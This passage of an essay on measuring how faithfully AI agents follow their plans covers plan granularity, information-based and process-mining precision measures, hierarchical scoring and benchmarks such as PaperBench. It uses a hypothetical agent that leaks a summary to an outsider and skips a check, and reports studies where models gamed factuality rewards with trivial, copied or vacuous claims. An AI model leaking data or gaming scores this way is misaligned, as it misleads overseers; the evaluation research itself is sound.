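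PDDL's advantage also comes from having fewer steps that match nothing in the human plan. In GPT-5 nano's ordinary-language plans, 29.4% of the steps matched no human step, compared with 15.4% in its PDDL plans. Counting splits as matches doesn't change these figures. For one task, finding the deals at an amusement park, the human plan had two steps. The ordinary-language plan had five, including a report on each deal's discount, eligibility and redemption, which adds work rather than just dividing the same work more finely.

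Splitting steps can also affect how well an agent carries out a plan. Aghzal and colleagues found that 68% of the splits in ordinary-language plans and 73% of those in PDDL plans made a previously unexecutable step executable, although splitting an already compact step could make it harder to carry out. The labels behind all these percentages call for caution. The researchers agreed with 82% of GPT-5 nano's judgments of whether agents had completed steps and 86% of its judgments of whether they had completed tasks, but they didn't check the labels for matching plans.

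### Keeping the trace fixed

To isolate the effect of granularity, researchers would need to score the same traces against several versions of one plan. There doesn't yet seem to be a study that does this with agents' plans, but an experiment could work as follows:

1. Collect runs that people agree were sound, and make a copy of each with one planted departure, such as an email to an outsider or a skipped check.
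2. Make other copies with harmless variations, such as a retry or an equivalent tool.
3. Write one plan for each task and rewrite it at several levels of detail, varying step count and specificity separately. The writer shouldn't see the trace, because a detailed plan based on the trace would fit it too well.
4. Score every trace against every version of the plan, with the same evaluator and matching rule.
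5. For each version, compare the share of departures detected with the share of sound runs that raise a false alarm.

Two runs of the sales agent illustrate what the comparison could reveal. The first is a sound run of nine calls, made up of the agent's first eight calls and the check that Plan C requires, inserted just before the email to the finance team. The second adds the email to the outsider, which is its one departure. In this example, any unmatched call raises an alarm, and each plan has the same matching rules as before.

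| Plan | Explained share: sound run | Explained share: run with the leak | Detects the leak | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/9 | 10/10 | No | No |
| B | 9/9 | 9/10 | Yes | No |
| C | 6/9 | 6/10 | Yes | Yes |

Only Plan B separates the two runs. Plan A never triggers an alarm and Plan C always does, so the manager can't use either to detect the leak. A lower pass mark for Plan C could separate the runs, since its explained share falls from 0.67 to 0.60. The experiment should therefore set the pass mark for each level of detail on a separate set of runs. It would also have to keep the matching rule fixed, whereas this example changes the rule along with the plan.

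The result could also depend on the kind of departure. If the agent skipped the check, a step in Plan C would be left unmatched, but a score against Plan B wouldn't reflect the omission because Plan B doesn't mention a check.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with checklists for grading written work. They varied the number of checks while keeping the texts and the language model that judged them the same. In one part, the model judged reports on the security of made-up computer systems, and a report passed only if it met every check. The researchers knew which reports were sound because they had planted the flaws themselves. In another part, the model judged answers and summaries that people had already labeled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources.

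| Texts and checklist | Checks | Good texts that passed | Flawed texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security reports, human-written checks | 2 | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| | 4 | 95.8% | 74.0% |
| | 6 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Answers and summaries, model-written checks | 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| | 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| | 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% |

For the security reports, the extra human-written checks caught more flaws without failing any more good reports. For the answers and summaries, increasing the number of checks from six to ten failed many more good texts without catching any more bad ones. More detail can make a score more informative or merely lower it, depending on what the detail requires. Model-written checks for the security reports passed only 2% to 21% of good reports, mostly because they required things the task didn't, such as advice on fixing a problem. Plan C's separate lookups of the lead and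 the analyst are probably a similar case.

Asgari and colleagues also show why the experiment should report detection and false alarms separately. One of their checklists caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of good ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set where 90% of reports were flawed, but 52% on a balanced set, hardly better than guessing. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing 637 faulty agent runs with clean ones and subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate.

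A method for planting departures from a plan also exists. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) started with 200 clean runs of written procedures and made six altered copies of each. Every copy had one fault, such as a missing step, two steps in the wrong order or an extra action. The best language-model judge that saw the trace raised no false alarms but missed 29% of the faulty copies. Singh and colleagues divide each procedure into broad tasks and finer sub-steps, and they acknowledge that their scores depend on how finely it is divided. But they didn't test the same procedure at several levels of detail. Doing so with their altered runs would come close to the experiment proposed here.

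Researchers can't tell from a fixed trace whether a more detailed plan changes what the agent does. To find out, they would have to give agents plans at randomly chosen levels of detail for the same tasks, with the same action budget, and compare the resulting runs.

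## Adjusting the score for how much the plan says

If vague plans score too high and detailed ones too low, an evaluator might try to correct the score for the plan's detail. A useful correction has to depend on what the plan rules out. Correcting for the number of steps is easiest, but that number depends on how the plan's author divided the text.

### Corrections based on length

The sales agent made nine calls, which is 4.5 calls per step for Plan A, 2.25 for Plan B and 1.125 for Plan C. Dividing coverage by this ratio lowers the score of any plan whose steps each absorb many calls:

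| Plan | Coverage | Calls per step | Coverage ÷ calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/2 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| B | 4/4 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 5/8 | 1.125 | 0.56 |
| A, rewritten in four steps | 4/4 | 2.25 | 0.44 |

The adjusted score rises with detail in the first three rows, but the last row shows that a vague plan can also score well. Its plan, "start the summary, continue it, finish it, send it out", names no file or recipient and still permits the email to an outside address (c9), yet it scores as well as Plan B. This happens because the step count cancels out in the division, so the adjusted score is the number of matched steps divided by the number of calls. A plan that repeated "do the next part of the job" nine times would therefore score 1.

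This correction also depends on how many calls the agent splits its work into. The agent that did most of the job in one script made three calls, so it would score 0.67 against Plan A, three times the score of the agent that made nine.

Another option is to compare each run with the average for plans of the same length, but an agent could then score higher by splitting the same plan into more steps. Oota and colleagues report that on website tasks, DeepSeek kept to 73.3% of its plans with fewer than four steps and 10.0% of those with eight to ten. Against these averages, an agent that keeps to a three-step plan would be 0.27 above average. If it had split the same plan into nine steps without adding any commitments, it would be 0.90 above average.

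Some published formulas contain a length correction that is easy to overlook. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, defines "simple stepwise adherence" for an agent that makes T calls under a plan of M steps. The formula compares the first call with the first step, the second with the second, and so on, then divides the number of matches by T or M, whichever is smaller. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, also lists a stepwise measure. Under the survey's formula, the sales agent scores 1/2 against Plan A, 1/4 against Plan B and 3/8 against Plan C. This ranking doesn't reflect anything a manager would care about, and none of the three comparisons reaches the ninth call, which is the leak. An agent that ran the search in Plan C and then stopped would get a perfect score of 1/1.

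### Fitness and precision as a pair

Process mining reports fitness and precision as separate numbers, so the flower model's perfect fit with the hospital's records appears next to its very low precision.

Adriansyah and colleagues calculate precision by first pairing each recorded trace with the most similar trace that the model permits. They then go through these traces one activity at a time, comparing the activities that the model permits next with those that came next somewhere in the log. If the model permits five and the log contains only one, the other four count against precision. In *Measuring Fitness and Precision of Automatically Discovered Process Models*, Augusto, Armas-Cervantes and colleagues criticize methods of this type for counting the unused alternatives without considering how much further behavior each one would allow.

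The most direct definition counts whole traces:

- Fitness (also called recall) = recorded traces that the model permits ÷ all recorded traces
- Precision = recorded traces that the model permits ÷ all traces that the model permits

Both fractions count each distinct trace once. If a model permits two traces, the log contains four, and they have one in common, then fitness is 1/4 and precision is 1/2.

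This works only if the number of permitted traces is finite. Plan B doesn't limit how many files the agent may open while it looks for the right one, so it permits infinitely many traces, as does a flower model. Dividing by infinity could count as zero, but then every plan that permits unlimited repetition would have the same precision, however strict it was otherwise.

### From counting traces to measuring growth

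Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues solve this problem by replacing the count with a measure of how fast the number of permitted traces grows with trace length (*Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications*, 2020).

They treat the traces that a model permits as a formal language, which is a set of "words" whose letters are actions. A language quotient is a measure of one language divided by the same measure of another. Fitness and precision are both quotients whose numerator measures the traces common to the log and the model. Any measure works if it is zero for an empty language and increases whenever a language gains a word. Counting the words has both properties as long as the languages are finite.

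For infinite languages, they start with topological entropy. If a language has N(n) words of length n, its entropy is the value that log₂ N(n) ÷ n approaches as n grows. (If the ratio keeps fluctuating, the definition uses the highest level it keeps returning to.) The hospital's flower model permits any of nine activities at every point, so it has 9ⁿ words of length n and an entropy of log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits per activity. A model that always permitted exactly two activities would also have an infinite language, but its entropy would be 1 bit per activity.

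Entropy alone isn't quite enough, because adding words to a language doesn't always make it grow faster. Polyvyanyy and colleagues give an example in which two models both have an entropy of 1.0, although one permits everything the other does and more. They fix this by adding a special symbol that leads from the end of each trace back to the start, so that a "word" becomes a chain of complete traces. Any new trace then gives more ways to continue the chain. The entropies in the example become 1.2925 and 1.585, and the researchers prove that the modified measure always rises when a language gains a word.

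In practice, the software represents the model as an automaton and makes a table of how many actions lead from each state to each other state. The table's largest eigenvalue, a number that standard programs can calculate, is the factor by which the number of chains multiplies with each additional action. Its logarithm is the entropy. Polyvyanyy and colleagues use the eigenvalue itself, which avoids having to choose a base for the logarithm:

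Precision = eigenvalue for the traces common to log and model ÷ eigenvalue for the model

Suppose the recorded runs opened zero, one or two files and then wrote a summary. The formula gives a precision of 1 for a model that allows exactly these runs, 0.96 for one that allows up to three files, and 0.91 for one that allows any number of files. Calculating the share of allowed runs that were recorded would instead give 1, 0.75 and 0.

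These figures illustrate monotonicity. If a model already permits every recorded trace, permitting more traces must lower its precision. If the model stays the same and the log gains new traces that the model permits, precision must rise. Without these guarantees, a difference between two precision scores could come from the formula rather than the models.

Real models often have to be scored on precision as well as recall. For one log from a 2012 process-mining challenge, Polyvyanyy and colleagues obtained a model with a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.063, which means the model fits everything in the log but rules out very little.

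### How existing measures fared

Wil van der Aalst's 21 conformance propositions state what such measures ought to do, and Syring and colleagues checked existing measures against them. Four of the widely accepted rules bear on precision:

- Two models that permit the same traces must get the same score, whatever notation they use.
- Removing traces that the model permits but nobody recorded must not lower precision.
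- Recording more traces that the model permits must not lower precision.
- A model that permits exactly the recorded traces must have a precision of 1.

Of 11 precision measures, seven broke the first rule and eight broke the second. Only the eigenvalue measure broke none of the propositions. One failure closely resembles the trouble with split steps. Changing a model to allow only two repetitions of an activity instead of unlimited repetitions can lower its "projected precision", even if nobody ever repeated the activity more than twice. The stricter model needs more states to keep count, and some of these states look imprecise when scored one at a time.

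Polyvyanyy and colleagues found similar problems when they ran ten measures on test data. In one test, two models permitted the same 120 orders of five activities, one by listing all 120 and the other by allowing any order. Only three measures, including their own, gave both models the same precision. Across three tests, every measure except theirs violated monotonicity at least once.

Experts don't always agree about which measures pass. Augusto and colleagues report that a popular fitness measure, based on the cost of aligning a trace with the model, gave 0.821 to one model and 0.672 to another that permitted everything the first did. That drop breaks a rule that Syring and colleagues say the measure meets. The score may have dropped because the measure divides the alignment cost by a worst-case cost that depends partly on the model. Changing the model can therefore change the denominator,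 much as splitting a step changes the denominator of coverage.

Measures designed for logs don't transfer easily to agents' plans, because a log may contain thousands of runs, while an agent usually carries out its plan once. When the log is a single trace that the plan permits, the numerator of eigenvalue precision is always 1. A plan that permits only that trace has a precision of 1, and a flower model with nine activities has a precision of 1/10. Sensible flexibility therefore counts as imprecision, because one run can't use all the options a good plan leaves open.

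The measure also treats each trace as either permitted or not. Plan B doesn't permit c9, so its precision and recall on this single run are both 0, as if the agent had ignored the plan completely. Augusto and colleagues instead compare stretches of k consecutive activities, which could give partial credit. They show that their measures obey the rules if k is large enough for the log.

### A plan's information in bits

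With only one run, it makes more sense to compare the plan with everything the agent might have done. Information theory gives a simple measure:

Information = log₂(possible traces ÷ permitted traces)

Suppose that a task has 1,024 possible traces, all equally likely.

| Traces that the plan permits | Information | Chance that a random trace follows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| 16 | 6 bits | 1/64 |
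| 1 | 10 bits | 1/1,024 |

Each bit of information in the plan halves the number of traces consistent with it. If the traces aren't equally likely, the information is −log₂ of the probability that a run would follow the plan.

Unlike step count, this quantity doesn't change when an author splits a step without changing which traces the plan permits. It is close to zero for a plan like "Do the task", and making a plan stricter can't reduce it. The bits from independent restrictions add up, so a plan that names one of four equally likely files (2 bits) and one of eight equally likely recipients (3 bits) carries 5 bits.

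An evaluator can report how much information a plan gives next to its fidelity score. Suppose the agent's trace follows both the 512-trace plan and the 16-trace plan, and completes nine of the ten steps in the exact plan. The pairs are (1, 1 bit), (1, 6 bits) and (0.9, 10 bits). The 6-bit plan is better than the 1-bit plan, because the agent followed both and the 6-bit plan gave the reader more information. Whether it is better than the exact plan depends on the reader. An auditor who needs an accurate record may prefer the 6-bit plan, which the agent followed completely, while someone looking for unexpected behavior may prefer the exact plan, which has more to check.

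Multiplying the two numbers would be too simple an adjustment. The products are 1, 6 and 9, so the plan that the agent broke scores highest. It would still score highest if the agent had completed only seven of its ten steps. Ranking by this product would reward agents for planning many steps and completing most of them.

### The mismatched-plan baseline

Counting possible traces is rarely practical, but an evaluator can get at vagueness in another way. A plan that says little will match many runs that have nothing to do with it. The procedure has three steps:

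1. Collect plans that agents wrote for other runs of similar tasks, at about the same level of detail.
2. Score the trace against each of these plans, with the same evaluator and matching rule.
3. Call the average s₀, and compare it with s, the score against the agent's own plan.

Here s is coverage. Suppose the baseline s₀ is 0.9 for plans as vague as Plan A and 0.1 for plans as detailed as Plan C.

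| Plan | s | s₀ | (s − s₀) ÷ (1 − s₀) | s − s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.525 |

The fourth column uses the same correction as Cohen's kappa. It doesn't help here, because when s is 1 the numerator and denominator are equal, so a perfect score stays perfect however vague the plan is. The margin, s − s₀, can't exceed 1 − s₀. Almost any similar plan would have fitted the run nearly as well as Plan A, so Plan A's margin can be at most 0.10.

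The margin shouldn't replace the fidelity score, though. An agent that completed only two of Plan C's eight steps would have a margin of 0.15 and rank above one that followed Plan A completely. The margin measures how much better the agent's own plan fits the run than an unrelated plan does, and a detailed plan can score well on it even if the agent abandoned most of the plan. Reporting s and s₀ side by side keeps readers from mistaking the margin for fidelity.

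The baseline s₀ falls as the unrelated plans carry more information. Say a trace scores 1 for following a plan and 0 for breaking it. If each unrelated plan permits half of all possible traces (1 bit), the trace will follow about half of the plans, and s₀ will be about 0.5. If each plan carries 6 bits, and so permits 1 in 64 traces, s₀ would be about 0.016. Real baselines will usually be higher, because plans for similar tasks have a lot in common.

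If the other plans come from flight bookings, every plan for the sales job will look informative, since no step about flights matches a spreadsheet. Plans for other months' sales summaries work better, but the evaluator should first change the month in them to October. Otherwise a judge could reject a vague plan for naming the wrong month, which would make s₀ too low.

### Which traces are permitted, and which are possible

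A serious objection to measuring information is that people can disagree about which traces a plan in ordinary language permits, as the two readings of "send it out" show. The two people who judged household runs for Oota and colleagues often disagreed about whether an agent had kept to its plan at all. Process models avoid this problem because a program can check whether they permit a trace.

Sampling reduces the problem. An evaluator can run agents on the task 100 times and ask several judges which traces would count as following the plan. If 50 do, the plan carries about 1 bit, and if only two do, it carries about 5.6 bits. If none do, the evaluator can't tell a plan with 7 bits from one with 70. The spread between the judges' counts shows how uncertain the estimate is.

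The result also depends on which traces the evaluator considers possible. Suppose the 1,024 traces in the earlier example include no emails to outsiders, and the evaluator then adds another 1,024 that do. A plan that names the finance team and permits 16 traces now carries 7 bits instead of 6. A plan that permits 512 of the original traces and all the new ones drops from 1 bit to 0.4. An evaluator who assumed that no agent would email an outsider would give no credit for naming the recipients, even though that detail exposes the leak.

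Using realistic probabilities doesn't fix this and can make it worse. If the agent emails an outsider in 1% of runs, a plan that rules this out gains log₂(1 ÷ 0.99), or 0.0145 bits. If there are two identical copies of a spreadsheet, naming the one to open is worth one bit, about 70 times as much. Bits measure how surprising a commitment is, but a manager may care most about ruling out something that rarely happens.

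### Padding

Any bonus for detail gives an agent a reason to add steps that are easy to complete. Adding "open a file", "use the search tool", "write some text" and "send an email" to Plan C would raise its coverage from 5/8 to 9/12 if one call may match several steps. The plan would look more detailed, and the agent would appear to follow it better.

The evidence here about agents' plans is indirect and comes from research on the same problem in scores for factual accuracy. FActScore and similar methods split a text into short claims, check each against a source such as Wikipedia, and report the share that the source supports. These claims correspond to the steps of a plan, and a writer can raise the score by adding claims that the source is sure to support.

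*Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; unrelated to the automaton method of the same name) showed how easy this is. Biographies from an ordinary version of the model Mistral 7B had a FActScore of 54.0%. Training the model to write trivial statements raised the score to 83.0%, and training it instead to repeat easy facts raised it to 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% with trivial statements.

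Their remedy resembles the measure of information in bits. It gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the probability of the claim for someone who already knows the obvious things, such as that the subject of a biography is a person and exists. It then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. This also removes the advantage of splitting a claim, because the whole and its parts can't all count. The scores changed as follows:

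| Biographies | FActScore | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |

The correction isn't free. With a different base score, it lowered ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%.

For plans, a similar rule would remove "open a file", since "open sales_oct.csv" already implies it. The rule would work much less well on steps that are specific but irrelevant. For example, an agent could promise to name its output summary.md and then do so. If it had 1,024 equally likely names to choose from, that promise would carry 10 bits, as much as the exact plan in the toy example, even though the agent takes no risk by making it and the manager learns nothing useful from it.

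Training can push models toward such irrelevant detail. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for the share and number of supported claims, and for relevance. To score relevance, a language model judged whether the answer was better than one from the original model. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows a different judge's choices between the trained and original models' answers.

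| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supported share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Supported share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Supported share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

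Rewarding detail improved scores on both automatic measures but made the answers worse. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said it had few details about him, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance mostly solved the problem, but the irrelevant statements returned when the weight on detail was high.

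The detail bonus can also be hidden in the formula. Chen and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by the total number plus 1, to avoid dividing by zero. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that this favors longer answers. An entirely correct answer earns 1/2 if it makes one claim and 10/11 if it makes ten. They retrained a model with a version of this reward for a tenth of the original training steps, and 36% of its biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the supported share by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method they tested that gave long answers.

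Without a bonus for detail, models can say too little. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that avoided errors by giving very short or uninformative answers. A reward for the number of claims, meant to counter this, made the answers less accurate.

Penalizing one trick can also lead a model to another. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from a set of passages and rewarded sentences that the passages supported. One model learned to copy the passages. When the researchers penalized copying, the share of vacuous sentences rose from 21.5% to 67.4%. They counted a sentence as vacuous if the question alone was enough to support it, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The model also declined to answer 64.5% of questions, up from 6.1%.

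Their solution gives credit only to sentences that are supported, not copied and not vacuous, and compares individual sentences instead of whole answers. At the median, the error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences among them rose by 46%. A similar test for plans would give no credit for a step that the user's request alone implies, such as "Prepare the summary" when the user asked for a summary.

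### Counting only the differences that matter

An evaluator can deal with several of these objections by counting outcomes instead of traces, so that traces with only harmless differences belong to the same outcome. For the sales job, a manager might care about which of the two files supplied the figures, which of eight possible groups received the summary, and whether the agent checked it first. That gives 2 × 8 × 2, or 32, outcomes. The evaluator weights them equally so that ruling out a rare leak counts as much as ruling out a common mistake.

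Plan A permits all 32 outcomes. Plan B settles only the recipients, which leaves four outcomes, and Plan C settles all three questions. The fidelity scores below are not lowered for harmless variation. They are based on the earlier assumptions that the team's address reaches only the lead and the analyst and that the figures came from the planned file.

| Plan | Coverage | Explained share | Outcomes permitted | Information |
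|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/2 | 9/9 | 32 | 0 bits |
| B | 4/4 | 8/9 | 4 | 3 bits |
| C | 7/8 | 8/9 | 1 | 5 bits |

Plan A's perfect scores now appear next to a zero, and naming the output file doesn't raise any plan's bit count. An agent that learned which questions count would have a reason to answer them in its plan, which is what the manager wants. But someone has to write the list of questions for each type of task, and the measure doesn't count anything they leave out. If nobody had thought to ask who would receive the summary, Plan B would also have 0 bits.

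## Scoring goals and sub-steps at several levels

Plans A, B and C describe the same job at three levels of detail, so an evaluator can nest them in a single plan, with broad goals at the top and exact steps at the bottom, and score the trace at every level. The evaluator then doesn't have to pick one level and correct for that choice.

### One plan with three levels

The method has four stages:

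1. Arrange the plan as a tree, with each goal's sub-steps beneath it.
2. Assign each call to the most detailed entry that covers it. If a call fits none of the exact steps, try the goals above them.
3. Calculate coverage at each level.
4. Report the levels side by side, or combine them into one score.

Plan C's eight steps fit under Plan B's four, which fit under Plan A's two:

| Top level (Plan A) | Middle level (Plan B) | Bottom level (Plan C) | Bottom steps matched |
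|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the summary | Find the sales file | Search files for "October sales"; open sales_oct.csv | 2 of 2 |
| | Compute totals by region | Compute totals by region | 1 of 1 |
| | Write the summary | Write summary.md; reopen it to check it | 1 of 2 |
| Send it out | Email it to the finance team | Look up the finance lead; look up the finance analyst; email the summary to the finance team | 1 of 3 |

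With the same matching rules as before, coverage is 2/2 at the top level, 4/4 at the middle level and 5/8 at the bottom level. Together, these scores suggest that the agent reached its goals by a somewhat different route from the one it stated.

The level at which each call matches is more informative. Five calls (c1, c2, c5, c6 and c8) match an exact step at the bottom level. Opening the second spreadsheet (c3), the failed computation (c4) and the lookup of the team's address (c7) fit only at the middle level. The email to an outside address (c9) fits only at the top, under "send it out". Scoring against Plan C alone left c3, c4, c7 and c9 unmatched, with nothing to distinguish the leak (c9) from the other three.

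A call is therefore a warning sign if it fits a broad goal but none of the steps meant to achieve it. The nested plan lets the manager see both the leak and the skipped check, while scoring against Plan B alone could reveal only the leak.

The sign isn't fully reliable. If the agent had looked up the date of the finance meeting before sending the summary, that harmless call might also match the plan only at the top level. An email to the finance team with the wrong file attached could match an exact step at the bottom level if the judge checked only the recipient.

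### How uneven detail shifts the weight

An evaluator can get a single score by working from the bottom up, giving each goal the average score of the entries directly beneath it. The four middle-level steps score 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/3. "Prepare the summary" gets the average of the first three, 0.83, and "send it out" gets 1/3. Those two scores average 0.58, compared with 0.63 if all eight bottom steps count equally.

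The two results differ because "send it out" has only three of the eight bottom steps but half of the total weight. The effect can be much larger. Suppose one half of a task has eight sub-steps and the other has two:

| What the agent misses | Loss if all ten sub-steps count equally | Loss if the two halves count equally |
|---|---|---|
| The whole second half | 20% | 50% |
| One sub-step in the first half | 10% | 6.25% |
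| One sub-step in the second half | 10% | 25% |

Neither weighting is right for every task. An agent that misses the whole second half should lose more than 20% if that half is getting a payment approved, but less than 50% if it is tidying up a folder.

In the sales plan, averaging upward gives each of the two lookups a weight of 1/6 and the check of the summary only 1/12. The lookups therefore account for 80% of the points the agent loses, although few managers would mind that it skipped them. The check matters more but has less weight because it shares its goal's weight with another step, and that goal is one of three under "prepare the summary".

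An evaluator can set the weights by hand, but people's weights may also depend on how the tree is drawn. Decision analysts encounter this with value trees, which divide a broad objective into attributes that people weight. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) reports that earlier experiments suggested an attribute receives more weight if it is higher in the tree or split into parts. It also warns that averages over large groups don't show that individuals have this bias. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that splitting an attribute can either raise or lower its weight. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* describes asking each person for weights with and without the hierarchy and modeling the bias. An evaluator could do the same with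 a manager and look for steps whose weight changes a lot.

### When a goal counts as met

So far, the evaluator has matched calls to each level separately. As a result, "email it to the finance team" counts as complete at the middle level even though two of its three sub-steps have no matching call. An evaluator who wants the levels to agree needs a rule for deciding when the agent has met a goal. There are three obvious candidates:

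- All sub-steps: the agent carried out everything beneath the goal.
- Accepted alternative: the agent used any one of several listed methods.
- End condition: a stated result is true, such as "the finance team has the summary".

The next table applies these rules to the sales agent. For the second rule, suppose the plan accepts looking up the team's shared address as an alternative to looking up the lead and the analyst.

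| Rule | Goals met at the top level | Goals met at the middle level |
|---|---|---|
| All sub-steps | 0/2 | 2/4 |
| Accepted alternative | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| End condition | 2/2 | 4/4 |

The first rule is as strict as Plan C, and one missing sub-step fails every goal above it. The second allows the different lookup but not the skipped check. It also replaces three sub-steps with two, so coverage at the lowest level rises to 6/7. The third rule doesn't catch the skipped check, because the summary exists, or the leak, because the finance team got its copy. The condition "the finance team has the summary and nobody else does" would catch the leak, but only if the author had thought to write it.

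A mixture probably works best, with most goals scored by their end conditions and checks and approvals scored as individual requirements. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, takes a similar approach. It scores a trace by checkpoints, most of which require an effect and list the tools that can produce it. Of the 4,651 checkpoints of this kind, 15.5% list two or more tools, and one lists twelve. A partial order specifies which checkpoints must come before others.

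### Hierarchical task networks

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, an older branch of AI, provides a formal version of the accepted-alternative rule. The designer of an HTN writes down every permitted way, called a method, of breaking a compound task into smaller ones. A task that is a single action is called primitive. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of leaving a house by either the stairs or the elevator. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) defines a solution as any sequence of actions that the agent can execute and that results from applying methods to the initial task until only primitive tasks remain.

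Reaching the right result by an unlisted method therefore doesn't count. In standard HTN planning, a compound task has no end condition of its own. *ChatHTN* (2025) adds one because some of its methods come from ChatGPT and might not achieve what they are supposed to. After the sub-tasks, it inserts a "verifier task" that changes nothing but can run only if the compound task's intended effects are true. *More than a Name?*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, describes other versions of HTN planning that also give compound tasks effects, with formal criteria for whether a method carries out its task.

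Checking a trace against such a hierarchy is called plan verification. The verifier must find a set of methods that turns the initial task into exactly the recorded actions, in an order that the methods permit. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that this problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, although a proposed answer can be checked quickly.

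Verification is hard because an action could belong to any of several tasks. If three goals each require opening a file, the verifier has to match the recorded openings to goals so that all three are satisfied. The proof uses a problem known to be hard, which is to choose a limited number of points in a network so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. Each line becomes a compound task with two methods, one for each end, and each point becomes an action. Additional tasks use up all the actions for the points that aren't chosen, so the sequence fits the hierarchy only if the remaining points solve the problem.

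Behnke and colleagues show that verification remains NP-complete even if actions have no preconditions or effects, no task can contain itself, and decomposition is only two levels deep. Allowing extra actions that no task calls for doesn't make it easier either. But if every method lists its sub-tasks in a fixed order, verification becomes like parsing a sentence with a grammar, and the time required grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Evaluators face a trade-off, because a fixed order also penalizes agents for harmless reordering.

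With nine calls and eight steps, a program can try every assignment, so none of this matters. It could matter for a trace of several hundred calls with many similar actions. A language-model judge that labels calls one at a time will always produce an assignment, but it may not be the best one.

Monitoring an agent during its run means deciding whether its actions so far could be the start of a valid solution, which can be harder still. Behnke and colleagues show that, for HTNs in general, a program can eventually confirm that the actions could start a valid solution, but may run forever if they could not. A plan in which no task can contain itself avoids this problem, because it has only finitely many decompositions.

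### PaperBench's requirement trees

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example of weighted scoring in a tree. Agents have to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The benchmark grades the replication, not fidelity to a plan, and the agents never see the requirements.

Each paper has its own tree. The top entry might require the agent to reproduce the paper's core contributions. Below it is an entry for each contribution, and below those are increasingly specific requirements. The divisions continue until an expert could check each requirement in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves. Some leaves check whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's.

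A judge passes or fails each leaf, and scores move upward as weighted averages:

Score of an entry = sum of (weight × score) over the entries beneath it ÷ sum of their weights

If an entry has two others beneath it, one with weight 3 and score 0.5 and the other with weight 1 and score 1, it scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4, or 0.625. People set the weights by importance, not difficulty. The final result gives the 20 papers equal weight, but the smallest tree has 94 entries and the largest has 2,551, so a single requirement can count for much more in one paper than in another.

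The combined score also hides large differences between kinds of requirement. OpenAI's o1 model scored 24.4% on the full trees but 43.4% on a version with only the code leaves. It wrote a lot of plausible code that didn't lead to matching results.

Starace and colleagues tested their automatic judge on replication attempts that people had graded leaf by leaf. The judge they chose, based on o3-mini, scored an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of a judge's verdicts that are right with the share of the correct verdicts it finds. A perfect score is 1.) The judge cost about $66 per paper, whereas an expert would have needed tens of hours.

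PaperBench grades only the leaves of its requirement tree, on the principle that meeting every requirement beneath an entry also meets the entry. This works when experts write a complete tree for a finished product, but an agent can reach a goal in its plan without doing the sub-steps, or do them all and still miss the goal. The sales agent emailed the finance team without doing the planned lookups. It could also have carried out all eight steps of Plan C and still leaked the summary.

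### Agent runs at several levels

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the method to traces of agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The benchmark has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. For every action, a judge decides which subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the action advanced or completed it. The researchers report results for actions, subgoals and whole tasks.

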